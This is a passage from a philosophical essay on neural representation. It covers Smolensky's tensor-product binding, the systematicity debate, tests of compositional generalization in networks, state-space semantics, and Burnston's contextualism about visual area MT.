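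Smolensky concludes that a network's constituents exist only approximately. "Brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the coffee and the cup together, so the whole doesn't divide cleanly into a part for each. He also concludes that they vary with context. The word "coffee" is the same in "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee", and only the words around it change. But in a network, he says, the context is inside the symbol, because it changes which units make up the symbol.

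The coffee patterns still resemble one another, and Smolensky thinks this resemblance explains why a network can treat coffee similarly in different settings. Jeffrey Elman got a similar result with a network that processed sentences one word at a time, so that its activity for a word depended on the sentence so far. Hadley (1996) reports in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity* that Elman found the patterns for one word in different contexts lay very close together, and that nouns formed separate clusters from verbs. So a word's pattern varied with context, but the word was still easy to identify.

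In the coffee example, different patterns carry the same meaning, but each pattern can still have a fixed meaning. The units in the table also have fixed meanings. The unit for a burnt smell stands for a burnt smell whether the coffee is in a cup or a can. Smolensky says that a realistic example would use finer features, but making the features finer doesn't make their meanings vary. The example shows that a concept can lack a fixed pattern even when every unit has a fixed meaning.

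The same article also makes meaning depend on the whole in a stronger sense. Smolensky proposes that a network's internal state represents the world correctly to the extent that the network meets its goals, such as predicting what it can't yet observe. When it fails, he says, one can't in general trace the failure to a particular state or part of a state. If so, there may often be no answer to Pohl and colleagues' question of whether V1 misrepresented the angle of the stripes or a later stage made the error. But Smolensky also says that learning procedures succeed because they solve the problem of assigning blame within a network, which suggests that tracing an error to its source is difficult rather than impossible.

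### Binding by multiplication

Subtracting patterns doesn't explain how a network could represent who loves whom. In 1990 Smolensky proposed a method for this, the tensor product, which binds a pattern for a thing to a pattern for its role by multiplying them. A small version needs only two numbers for each pattern:

JOHN = (1, 0), MARY = (0, 1), agent = (1, 1), patient = (1, −1).

The agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. To represent John as the agent, the network multiplies each number in JOHN by each number in agent. This gives a grid of four numbers, which are the activities of four units. Written one row after the other, the grids for the two people in "John loves Mary" are

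JOHN ⊗ agent = [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and MARY ⊗ patient = [[0, 0], [1, −1]].

Adding them gives the whole thought, and swapping the roles gives a different one:

John loves Mary = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

Mary loves John = [[1, −1], [1, 1]].

(The example leaves out the verb, which would need a pattern and a role of its own.)

The network recovers the agent by multiplying the grid by agent/2, which is (½, ½). In "John loves Mary", the top row gives 1 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 1 and the bottom row gives 1 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 0, so the result is (1, 0), which is JOHN. Multiplying by patient/2 gives (0, 1), which is MARY. JOHN and MARY don't interfere with each other's recovery because the two role patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives zero.

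No single unit stands for John as the agent. The top-left unit is 1 whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. The top-right unit is 1 when John loves Mary but 0 when John loves John, even though he is the agent in both. In this small example, the top-left unit does count how many times John appears, because his pattern, (1, 0), affects only the top row. If the names had patterns spread over both rows, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), every unit would mix contributions from both people.

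John's contribution changes with his role, from [[1, 1], [0, 0]] as agent to [[1, −1], [0, 0]] as patient. As with coffee, different patterns carry the same content. But here the variation follows an exact rule, and the network can recover JOHN without error. The parts of a code can therefore depend on context and still be exact.

### Parts that are present and parts that are recoverable

van Gelder, in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, distinguishes two styles of compositionality, one typical of classical models and one typical of connectionist models. In the classical style, which he calls concatenative, the whole physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. The parts needn't sit side by side. Lormand points out in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) that they can also follow one another in time, as in speech. In the other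 style, which van Gelder calls functional, the whole needn't contain its parts, but there are reliable procedures for building it from them and for getting them back.

*Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* compares two ways of combining the patterns (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.6). Placing them end to end gives six numbers, in which both original patterns remain visible. Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other gives nine numbers, starting with 0.07, 0.04 and 0.06, and neither pattern appears among them.

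But in the example of John and Mary, the difference between the two styles depends on what one counts as the vehicle. Applying both recovery steps to "John loves Mary" gives JOHN in one place and MARY in another, which is a concatenation. The steps lose no information, because they only describe the same four numbers along different axes. One direction in the space of activity patterns carries the content "John is the agent" in every thought the code can express, although no single unit does. Someone who counts directions as vehicles can therefore say that the whole contains its parts and that the parts have fixed contents, while someone who counts only units will deny both.

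Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, uses a less tidy functional code. It learns to compress several patterns into one pattern the size of a single input, and then to unpack it. To represent a nested phrase, the network feeds the compressed pattern back in as one of the inputs for the next compression. The parts can be recovered, but not by a simple change of axes.

### Whether recoverable parts cause anything

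In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a part has to be present to have effects. In a classical machine, a thought about John contains a symbol for John, and operations can respond to that symbol. In a tensor product, the network's units carry only the finished grid. Fodor and McLaughlin regarded the parts of the grid as imaginary and therefore unable to explain what a network does next.

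Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied with an experiment. He used a RAAM to encode 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John", each as a pattern over 13 units. He then trained a second network to turn the patterns for 75 active sentences into the patterns for their passives without first extracting the words. When he tested it on the other 50 active sentences, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. The reverse transformation worked equally well.

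This shows that a network can respond to the structure of a sentence without first recovering its parts. It is weaker evidence that a network can do so for new sentences, because the RAAM had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, including those in the test, and only the transformation was new. The transformation network had also trained on more than half of the active sentences. Chalmers says that people need far less exposure, and he offers the network as proof of what is possible, not as a model of learning.

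A simpler reply uses the John and Mary code. Suppose a later unit adds the two numbers in the top row and halves the result. Its value is 1 when John loves Mary or himself, and 0 when Mary loves John or herself. The later unit therefore responds to whether John is the agent, although no single unit in the grid indicates this and the pattern JOHN never appears separately. Replacing John with Mary as the agent changes what the later unit does, which seems to be enough for a part to have effects.

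Hadley similarly argues, in general terms, that the parts of a representation have effects in both classical and distributed systems, and that in both cases these effects depend on other machinery. A classical symbol does nothing by itself, because it needs an algorithm to find it and act on it. In a distributed system, the patterns for the parts give the whole pattern its mathematical properties, and those properties affect processing when the right connections are in place.

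Part of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection still holds, though. The grid for "John loves Mary" is also equal to (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1). Divided this way, it binds patterns other than JOHN and MARY to a different pair of roles, and the four numbers give no reason to prefer the original division. So recovering parts from a pattern doesn't establish that the network uses them. A scientist also has to show that later stages respond to those parts, as the unit that reads the top row does.

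Smolensky conceded more than he needed to in his own reply. He held that only the vectors (the lists of unit activities) have causal effects, while the classical structures they encode explain compositionality "acausally". Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, wrote that this sounded "suspiciously like the offer of a free lunch". That is a fair criticism of Smolensky's wording, because it is unclear how a structure that makes no difference to what happens can explain anything. But it doesn't apply to Hadley's version, in which the parts do make a difference. Hadley had complained a year earlier that Smolensky conceded too much on this point.

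### Whether networks have to be systematic

Fodor and McLaughlin's second argument doesn't depend on whether recoverable parts have effects. They accepted that Smolensky could perhaps wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents "Mary loves John". But he could just as easily wire one that pairs "John loves Mary" with an unrelated thought. They argued that if it is a law of nature that minds are systematic, a theory has to explain why minds couldn't have been unsystematic.

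Smolensky replied in 1994 that the classical theory doesn't explain this either, because it builds systematicity into the definition of a symbol system. Hadley thinks this is too harsh, because programs that parse and generate sentences show roughly what a classical explanation would look like, even if classicists haven't supplied the details. But these programs are an extra assumption, since a brain might have evolved them just as it might have evolved suitable connections. Hadley also doubts the supposed law, since there is substantial evidence that children aren't strongly systematic when they begin to learn a language.

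Chalmers argues that Fodor and McLaughlin ask about the wrong possibilities. The relevant question is whether systematic minds would still develop if conditions were somewhat different. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic, but that doesn't make it an accident that people are. Chalmers admits that connectionists had so far described networks that behave systematically without explaining why a developing brain would become such a network. The objection holds on this point, but it also applies to classical theories until someone explains where the right grammar and algorithms come from.

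None of these replies settled the dispute. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had a non-classical explanation of systematicity. McLaughlin (2009) still maintained in *Systematicity redux* that thought is systematic, and that connectionism can't be an adequate alternative to a language of thought unless it explains why.

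### The independence of the parts

Martin and Doumas accept that the brain is a network but object to binding by multiplication. In *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure* (2017), they consider the sentence "Fun games waste time". Someone who understands it also knows that "waste" keeps its meaning with other subjects and objects. One way to achieve this, they say, is to represent "waste" independently of the words around it and to represent the grammatical relations separately. They argue that multiplication destroys this independence because it mixes the pattern for a part with the pattern for its role.

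The tensor product makes this easy to check. One can measure the overlap between two patterns by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For things f and f′ in roles r and r′, the overlap is

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′).

If the roles are orthogonal, r · r′ is 0, so John as agent overlaps no more with John as patient than with Mary as patient. What a network learns about John in one role therefore does not carry over to the other. Suppose a network learns to give a warning whenever John is the agent, using the unit that averages the top row. When John is the patient, that unit's value is 0, so the network gives no warning.

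One remedy is to choose role patterns that overlap, such as (1, 1) for the agent and (1, 0) for the patient. The warning unit then responds at half strength when John is the patient and Mary is the agent. Recovery is still exact. The grid for "John loves Mary" is now [[1, 1], [1, 0]], and multiplying it by (0, 1) returns JOHN. But a half-strength response is a poor substitute for knowing that John is the same person in either role.

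The other remedy is to recover JOHN from the grid first and attach the warning to the recovered pattern, which is the same in both roles. This restores independence completely. But Chalmers thought his network was non-classical because it worked on the whole pattern without extracting its parts, and this remedy gives that up. He says a network that always had to extract the parts first would essentially be implementing a classical machine.

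Martin and Doumas's objection therefore holds for processes that use the bound pattern directly, but not for the tensor product as a way of storing information. If what people learn about John as agent carries over fully to John as patient, a brain that used tensor products would often need to unbind them. A code based on synchronous firing wouldn't need to, because the same neurons stand for red wherever the red thing is.

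### What networks have shown since

For a long time, evidence from networks seemed to favour the classicists. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that the standard networks of the time couldn't show strong systematicity, which is roughly the ability to handle a familiar word in a position it never occupied in training. Phillips also denied that the distinction between concatenative and functional compositionality was the critical issue. Lake and Baroni titled their 2018 paper on recurrent networks *Generalization without systematicity*. Five years later, they made the claim of human-like systematicity that Goodale and Mascarenhas disputed.

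Doing well on such tests doesn't show what a network's internal parts are like. Pavlick argues in *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) that a systematic network must use the same representations of Jo, Sam and loving in "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo", with the same roles and the same way of combining them. She notes that networks often, but not always, entangle concepts in ways that violate this requirement.

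Mistakes don't prove that a network lacks separate parts either. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes a model that has separate parts for colour and shape but labels a blue circle red because it is biased towards red. The researchers therefore looked inside networks that had learned to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three of the images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it. The researchers searched for a small set of connections that could detect "inside" but not "touching", then removed it to see whether the rest of the network lost only the ability to detect "inside".

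They found many such sets in networks for images and for language, though most networks didn't divide their task perfectly. Pretraining on text made the division more consistent in language models. Removing the connections gives stronger evidence than finding them, because a search through a large network might find connections that can do a job the full network does in some other way. But these parts are pieces of a computation, and a network could have a separate mechanism for "inside" even if the activity patterns passing through it changed meaning from one context to the next.

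More recent work has concentrated on what counts as a new combination. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), for example, tests models on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. During training, a model sees every fact by itself, along with questions that chain facts together, such as where Barack's wife was born. But 5 per cent of the facts never appear in a chain until the test. A model that has learned one of these facts as a reusable part should be able to use it in a chain.

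Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied operations instead of facts. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of six letters. Some models learned only from the final answers, while others also learned to write out the result of each step. The researchers then tested both kinds on sequences that hadn't appeared in training.

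In one version of the task, each operation replaced every letter with another according to its own random table, so different sequences of operations almost always had different overall effects. Models trained only on final answers scored 90 to 100 per cent on new strings when the sequence was familiar, but zero on new sequences, even those with just two operations. A model could therefore apply two operations in one order but not in the other, which is the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said one never finds in a mind. Models that wrote out each step were nearly perfect on the same test.

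Models trained only on final answers did much better when the operations were ones such as sorting the letters of a string or picking out its most common letter. Pruthi and colleagues found that this success came largely from test sequences that were equivalent to sequences in training. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the letter first and then sorting, so a model that has learned one order can already answer the other. Accuracy was about 4 per cent when no test sequence shared even a weak equivalence of this kind with a training sequence, and about 70 per cent when every test sequence had an equivalent in training.

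The low score depends on a very broad definition of equivalence, under which two sequences need to agree on only 1 per cent of strings. When the researchers required agreement on at least 95 per cent, models scored 84 per cent on a test that was supposed to share nothing with training, because the test still included sequences that matched training sequences on a smaller share of strings. An experimenter who checked only that the test sequences were new could therefore conclude that a network had learned reusable parts when it had learned whole functions.

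Most of these models were small, with three layers, but the researchers saw similar trends in networks with twelve. They also gave Llama 3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, additional training in predicting the output of computer programs. It improved a good deal on programs that did the same job as those in the additional training, but only slightly on the rest. The Llama result is weaker evidence because real programs differ in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

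Pruthi and colleagues group *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) with studies that find networks can generalise if their training includes enough different combinations. These findings are compatible with Pruthi and colleagues' own results, which don't rule out that a network could learn to combine operations internally.

The success of the models that write out each step doesn't favour Smolensky's kind of part either. Such a model writes down the intermediate string and then reads it back, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine does, so the parts of its calculation are physically present in van Gelder's concatenative sense. A person applying two unfamiliar letter tables would probably write down the intermediate string too, so a model that can't do the task without writing it down isn't clearly failing to think as people do.

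But writing out the steps doesn't make an operation fully independent of its surroundings. Pruthi and colleagues varied how often each operation appeared in each position during training and testing, and both kinds of model performed worse the more these frequencies differed. Models that wrote out their steps also struggled when the number of operations was far from the number they had trained on. The models had learned each operation partly in terms of where it appeared. Smolensky values parts that adapt to their context because they can carry details such as those of coffee in a cup, but in these models dependence on context caused errors because the correct operation was the same in every position.

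## The case for meaning as position among other patterns

Smolensky thought a network could treat coffee in a cup and coffee in a can alike because their patterns of activity are similar. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that such similarity is the basis of meaning, so that a pattern means what it does because it lies near some patterns and far from others. If he is right, a brain could keep its meanings even if every neuron changed what it responded to.

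"Near" and "far" describe distances in a mathematical space. The firing rates of 100 neurons at one moment are 100 numbers, the coordinates of one point in a space of 100 dimensions. Churchland treated a concept as a region of this space. *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth, 2019) illustrates the idea with two regions, each with a prototype of its concept at the centre. Fodor and his co-author Ernest Lepore, who opposed the view, named it state-space semantics.

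*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) lists several findings that the view would explain. People largely agree about which things are similar, and they identify a word faster just after seeing a related one. Networks also seem to arrange their patterns sensibly. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English text, grouped hard "c" with "k" and separated consonants from vowels.

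For patterns to be about the world, the distances between them should also match relations between things in the world. Philosophers now call this match structural representation. *Neural Representations Unobserved* (Facchin, 2024) cites Nicholas Shea's definition of a structural representation as a collection of representations in which a relation among the vehicles represents a relation among the things they stand for.

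### Rotating a whole code

Suppose two neurons respond to tones. At first, neuron 1 fires for high tones and neuron 2 fires for loud ones. Each pair of numbers below gives the firing rates of neurons 1 and 2.

| Tone | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Low, quiet | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| High, quiet | (5, 0) | (7, 4) |
| Low, loud | (0, 5) | (0, 3) |
| High, loud | (5, 5) | (3, 7) |

The second code turns the first through about 53 degrees and then shifts it so that no firing rate is negative. If the original rates are x and y, the new ones are

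x′ = 0.6x − 0.8y + 4 and y′ = 0.8x + 0.6y.

Both neurons have changed what they respond to. Neuron 1 used to track only pitch, but it now fires faster for high tones and slower for loud ones. Neuron 2 used to track only loudness, but it now fires faster for both high tones and loud ones. But the distances between the tones haven't changed. The low, quiet tone was 5 away from the high, quiet one, and it is now √(3² + 4²) = 5 away. The other five distances haven't changed either.

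Rotating the code changes the meanings of whole patterns as well as those of single neurons. If the original code also covers intermediate pitches, (4, 0) stands for a quiet, fairly high tone in that code and a quiet, low tone in the rotated one. No single list of what each pattern means is correct for both codes. Only the positions of the tones relative to each other stay the same.

Whether the content stays the same depends on what later stages do. Suppose a later stage reads pitch by copying neuron 1. After the rotation, its reading is 4 for the low, quiet tone and 3 for the high, loud one, which is the wrong order. To recover the pitch, it would have to compute 0.6(x′ − 4) + 0.8y′, which gives 5 for both high tones and 0 for both low ones. Pohl and colleagues define neural content by how later stages read the activity, so the rotation changes the content unless those stages adjust. If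 a theory bases content on distances alone, the content is unchanged and the later stage misreads it.

Distances matter more clearly for what an animal learns next. If a later stage generalizes from one tone to others according to how near they are, it will learn the same things from either code. Something like this rotation may occur in real brains, since grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, largely keep their relations to one another when an animal moves to a new room.

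### Comparing two spaces

Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that the view gives no way to establish when two people mean the same thing. Churchland counted two concepts as similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space, which requires a way to tell when two people's spaces are the same. Fodor and Lepore argued that the spaces must at least have the same dimensions, and that those dimensions must have the same content, such as pitch or loudness. Deciding when two dimensions have the same content is the problem of sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to solve.

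Fodor and Lepore also objected that the view is holistic, meaning the content of each thought depends on the content of all the person's other thoughts. What someone means by "dog" would then depend on what they mean by "lightbulb". Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible.

In a 1998 reply subtitled *The Fodor–Lepore Challenge Answered*, Churchland argued, as Laakso and Cottrell did, that the dimensions needn't match as long as the distances do. Laakso and Cottrell present the same m stimuli to two networks and measure the distance between every pair of patterns in each. This produces two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and they use the correlation between the lists as their measure of similarity. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging a space doesn't change the correlation, and the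 networks can have different numbers of units. For the two codes in the table, the correlation is exactly 1.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The inputs were measurements of light at different wavelengths. They encoded the measurements in three ways to imitate species with different senses, and added a fourth code that only numbered the samples from 1 to 627. They trained five networks on each code and compared the patterns over each network's three hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Correlations between networks with the same code were all above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings of the measurements were above 0.8, and correlations between these networks and the ones trained on numbered samples were somewhat lower.

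This agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the three encodings of the measurements were already similar. The distances in two of them correlated at nearly 1, and those in the third correlated at about 0.6 with each. The numbered samples were a harder test, since their distances were almost unrelated to those in the three encodings. But the samples were in order of colour, so the numbers still carried some information about the category.

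In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. Those with three to ten had very similar distances among their hidden patterns if they used the same input code, with an average correlation of 0.934. They hadn't simply copied their inputs, because these distances correlated at only 0.23 with the distances among the measurements and 0.33 with those among the numbered samples. But the correlation between networks trained on measurements and those trained on numbered samples fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained the networks for less time.

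The method answers the objection about dimensions because it compares two spaces without assigning content to any axis. The experiments are weaker evidence that creatures with different senses arrive at the same concepts, because all the networks learned the same five labels. That training would draw the reds together and separate them from the blues whatever the input. In the second experiment, even this shared training left little agreement between the two kinds of input.

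Neuroscientists now compare brains and models in much the same way. Comparing a model with brain recordings is hard because researchers have to work out which unit in the model corresponds to which neuron or small volume of a brain scan. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) avoids this problem by using a table of distances, which "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons" (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024, *The topology and geometry of neural representations*).

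These comparisons leave out information that can still matter. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers can draw wrong conclusions about mechanisms from them, and that this could explain contradictory findings about how far artificial networks resemble primate vision. For example, the distances in the two tone codes match perfectly, but a later stage needs different connections to read pitch from each. Similar patterns also may not reflect similar contents. Facchin suggests that a smiling face and a puppy might produce similar activity because the person judges both to be good.

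### When different things share one structure

Laakso and Cottrell's method relies on knowing which stimulus produced each pattern. Without that knowledge, the distances between patterns don't determine which pattern stands for which tone. The four tones form a square, which can be mapped onto itself in eight ways without changing any distance. One of these mappings exchanges pitch and loudness by swapping the high, quiet tone with the low, loud one and leaving the other two in place. The patterns could also stand for the four corners of a square room, so the distances alone can't determine whether the activity is about sound or space.

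A less regular arrangement might match itself in only one way, but it could still match something else. Facchin notes that one can always find a structural match if the mapping is arbitrary enough. For instance, one can pair any four patterns with any four objects, then count two objects as "related" whenever their patterns are close. He sets such mappings aside because a brain probably couldn't use them. Some defenders of structural representation add other conditions. Shea appeals to a representation's function, and Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to both its function and the information it carries.

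These additions solve the problem for the tones. The patterns are about sound because sounds cause them and the animal uses them to respond to sounds. But the causes also determine which pattern stands for the high, quiet tone, so it is unclear what position adds. Perhaps position matters most for patterns that have not occurred before. If the animal hears a medium-pitched tone for the first time, the original code might produce (2.5, 0), halfway between the patterns for the low and high quiet tones. A later stage could then treat the new tone as intermediate, even though the animal has had no chance to learn what that pattern stands for.

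### Similar contents and identical contents

If distances determine content, a change in one part of the space affects the rest. Suppose an animal has 100 patterns and learns something that moves one of them. Its distance from each of the other 99 will usually change, so the content of every pattern changes slightly. But each of the other patterns keeps 98 of its 99 distances, and only 2 per cent of all the distances have changed. A defender of the view can say that the contents are still very similar, and that similarity is enough.

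Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "dead" only had to express something similar to being dead, it could express being comatose on one's deathbed, and the sentence could then be true while Nixon was alive. Similarity is also a poor guide to behaviour. A landscape with a tiger may look much like one without, and an animal's survival can depend on the difference.

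Their underlying point is that things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. The low, quiet tone is equally far from the high, quiet one and the low, loud one, but an animal that runs from loud noises needs to tell the last two apart. Churchland could reply that a brain will place things far apart if they call for different actions. That would answer the tiger example, but the distances would then depend on what the animal needs to do and might change with the task.

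Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity can't support compositionality. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they think compositionality requires words to keep their meanings from phrase to phrase. To show that similarity is too weak for this, they point out that "cat" is similar in meaning to part of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence is similar to part of "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" isn't similar to any part of the sentence about the explosion.

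The example shows that similarity can be lost over a chain of comparisons, though it doesn't quite fit the argument, because the sentence about the leopard isn't part of the sentence about the explosion. This loss would be a problem if a word's meaning in each phrase were only similar to its meaning elsewhere. But within one mind at one moment, a pattern has an exact position that the thinker can use twice, which is enough for the inference from turtles to Ferraris. Mere similarity becomes a problem when comparing different people, or the same person at different times.

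Position may explain single concepts better than whole thoughts. On a map, placing one dot to the left of another can represent only one kind of relation, that the first place is west of the second. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* recounts Shea's argument that sentence-like thoughts are different because the way their elements combine puts few limits on which relations they can represent.

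### Whether anyone has observed structural representations

Many philosophers like structural representations because they seem to let meaning have physical effects. If a map's shape determines what it represents, then the content causes whatever the shape causes. Facchin replies that such maps would be working parts of the brain, so neuroscientists should be able to observe them, and he argues that none has.

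He uses a definition by Paweł Gładziejewski that is modelled on an ordinary map. The parts of the map correspond one to one with parts of the terrain, and a relation among the map's parts mirrors a relation among the terrain's parts. The traveller's chance of success depends on how well the two match. The map also has to be useful when the terrain isn't acting on it, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip with a map of Tokyo. The traveller must also be able to discover the map's errors.

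Single neurons don't meet this definition, because nobody has found a principled way to divide one neuron's response into parts that stand for parts of a stimulus. Maps in the cortex look more promising because, in V1 for example, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places in the visual field. But Facchin argues that this layout doesn't guide the animal's actions, because the animal would behave as before if one could move the neurons without changing their connections.

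He supports this with an experiment in which Hartmann and co-workers connected infrared sensors to the part of rats' cortex that maps the surface of the body. The sensors' arrangement matched the body map in some rats but not in others. Rats with mismatched sensors learned more slowly but eventually did just as well. The result isn't decisive, because slower learning could mean that the layout matters. Facchin also acknowledges that the experiment changed which sensors the neurons received signals from.

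A map might instead depend on which neurons activate which others. Facchin objects that neurons respond to too many things to correspond one to one with parts of the world. Neurons in the visual area MT, for example, are sensitive to an object's direction, speed, size and position. Jonny Lee suggested to him that neural maps could be messier than textbook maps and still be maps. Facchin answers that a map can use one dot for both Rome and Paris if its other dots are accurate, but it stops being a map if nearly every dot has this fault.

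In the rotated code, neither neuron corresponds to a single property of the tones, but each pattern corresponds to exactly one tone. A defender could therefore treat patterns instead of neurons as the parts of the map. Facchin accepts that spaces of patterns are structured like the things they represent. But he denies that such a space is a physical map, because the same neurons can't produce two patterns at once, while the towns on a map are all present at the same time. Shea's definition allows for a collection of separate vehicles, but Facchin replies that a collection of patterns from different times is an abstract set and can't be a working part of a brain.

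Facchin concludes that these philosophers must give up either explaining the mind by the brain's working parts or claiming that those parts literally include representations. But he allows that, much as in Churchland's view, each pattern could have its content because of its place in a whole set of patterns, even if the set isn't a map in the brain. He objects that this kind of content has no effects of its own, because it doesn't depend on the pattern's physical form.

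That objection seems hasty, because the connections that determine how later stages would respond to neighbouring patterns exist even though only one pattern is active at a time. If those stages respond similarly to nearby patterns, the distances between patterns affect what the animal does. But this doesn't show that the match between those distances and the world has any effect. To test that, experimenters would have to alter the distances and see whether the animal did worse as the match declined.

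## The case that context helps to fix meaning

In the two codes for tones, the firing rates (4, 0) stood for a fairly high tone before the rotation and a low one after it. The philosopher Daniel Burnston thinks that parts of the brain similarly represent different things in different contexts. On his view, which he calls contextualism, a neuron or brain area can have a definite content in each context without having the same content in all of them.

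Burnston (2015), in *Perceptual Context and the Nature of Neural Function*, contrasts this view with absolutism, which holds that a single description explains what a brain area does in every context. Much of neuroscience has followed absolutism, labelling one area as the place for motion, another for colour and another for faces.

### From motion area to multipurpose area

Burnston's main example is the middle temporal area, or MT, which neuroscientists have traditionally treated as the visual system's motion detector. Its neurons respond selectively to the direction and speed of moving patterns, and their firing predicts a monkey's reports about motion.

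Many of these neurons also respond to binocular disparity, the small difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images, which is a cue to depth. Maunsell and Van Essen noticed this in 1983 and concluded that disparity merely modified MT's signal about motion. They reasoned that if a motion area represented depth at all, it would represent movement towards or away from the animal, and they found no sign of that.

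Later experiments varied motion and depth separately. Burnston's *Getting over Atomism* cites 1998 work by DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome, which found that 94 per cent of MT neurons were selective for both. Neurons with similar depth preferences lay close together, but this map of depth cut across the map of motion. Palanca and DeAngelis then found that many MT neurons responded to disparity when nothing was moving. MT's firing also predicts monkeys' judgements of how far away things are, and electrically stimulating the area can change those judgements. More recent studies found that MT responds to the tilt and slant of surfaces.

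Neuroscientists have divided other visual areas into parts, but an absolutist can't divide MT into a motion part and a depth part if nearly every neuron belongs to both. The absolutist could instead look for a broader label. "Pattern motion" covers leftward and rightward motion, but Burnston finds no label that covers motion, distance and slant and still distinguishes MT from its neighbours. For example, "processing visual information" describes MT but also many other areas.

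This is good evidence against a one-word label for MT, but weaker evidence that the meaning of MT's activity changes with context, because one population can carry two variables at once. Suppose rightward motion adds 10 spikes a second to two neurons, A and B, while a near object adds another 10 to A and a far object adds another 10 to B.

| Stimulus | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightward, near | 20 | 10 |
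| Rightward, far | 10 | 20 |
| Leftward, near | 10 | 0 |
| Leftward, far | 0 | 10 |

A rate of 10 in neuron A is ambiguous, because it can mean rightward and far or leftward and near. But every stimulus produces a different pair of rates in the two neurons, so each pair can have a fixed content that includes both direction and depth. A larger population could cover stationary objects as well. To show that the meaning of the population's activity changes, an experimenter would have to find the same pattern across MT standing for different things in different contexts, and none of the findings above is an example of this.

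### Decomposition without fixed labels

Some philosophers go further than Burnston and argue that if what a part does depends on context and on its interactions with other parts, scientists can't explain the whole by dividing it up. Rathkopf, for example, argues that large interactive systems need explanations based on the overall pattern of connections, such as how many of a network's shortest routes pass through a given point.

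Burnston replies that this argument works only against a view he calls atomism, which makes two claims. One is that scientists can specify what a part does with little reference to the rest of the system. On this view, the surroundings may stop the part from working but don't change its job. The other is that scientists should explain the whole from these independent jobs, and never the other way round. Context-dependence refutes atomism, but Burnston thinks decomposition requires only that scientists can say what each part does within a given context, and that the jobs of different parts vary in different ways as the context changes.

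He illustrates this by comparing MT with V4, an area that neuroscientists traditionally associate with colour and form. V4 also responds to motion and depth, so a list of features wouldn't separate the two areas. But perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of V4 neurons respond to edges that only movement makes visible, and MT doesn't. Both areas respond to the finer aspects of depth, but V4 is also sensitive to curvature, so it can represent a bulge towards the viewer, which MT is poorly suited to do.

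I think Burnston is right that the drastic conclusion doesn't follow. Also, the contextual version of compositionality requires only that parts have meanings within each context, and the unit r, which fires exactly when a stimulus s and a context c differ, meets that requirement. But the condition that parts vary in different ways is easy to satisfy, since almost any two neurons will differ in some context. Burnston answers this objection by saying that scientists can also use anatomy, such as patterns of connections, to decide which neurons to group. The condition about what each part does within a context is harder to meet, because it requires a way to distinguish what a neuron represents from what it merely responds to.

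### Why responses are not enough

Pressing on a closed eye produces flashes of light, which suggests that neurons in the retina respond to pressure. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023), in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs*, ask why nobody concludes that these neurons represent pressure as well as light. Recordings would favour that hypothesis, since it predicts responses that the light-only hypothesis doesn't. Similarly, alcohol affects the vestibular system, which provides the sense of balance, but nobody thinks this system represents how much a person has drunk.

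Neuroscientists reject some hypotheses about what neurons in the eye represent because they believe the eye is for seeing. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argue that no amount of neural data can settle what a neuron represents without an assumption of this kind about its function. Suppose a neuron in visual cortex responds only to long, rope-like shapes. Two scientists could agree on every recording and still disagree about what the neuron represents. One thinks it helps the animal avoid danger, and concludes that it represents snakes and that its response to a garden hose is a mistake. The other thinks it helps to describe the scene, and concludes that it represents long shapes and that its response to the hose is correct.

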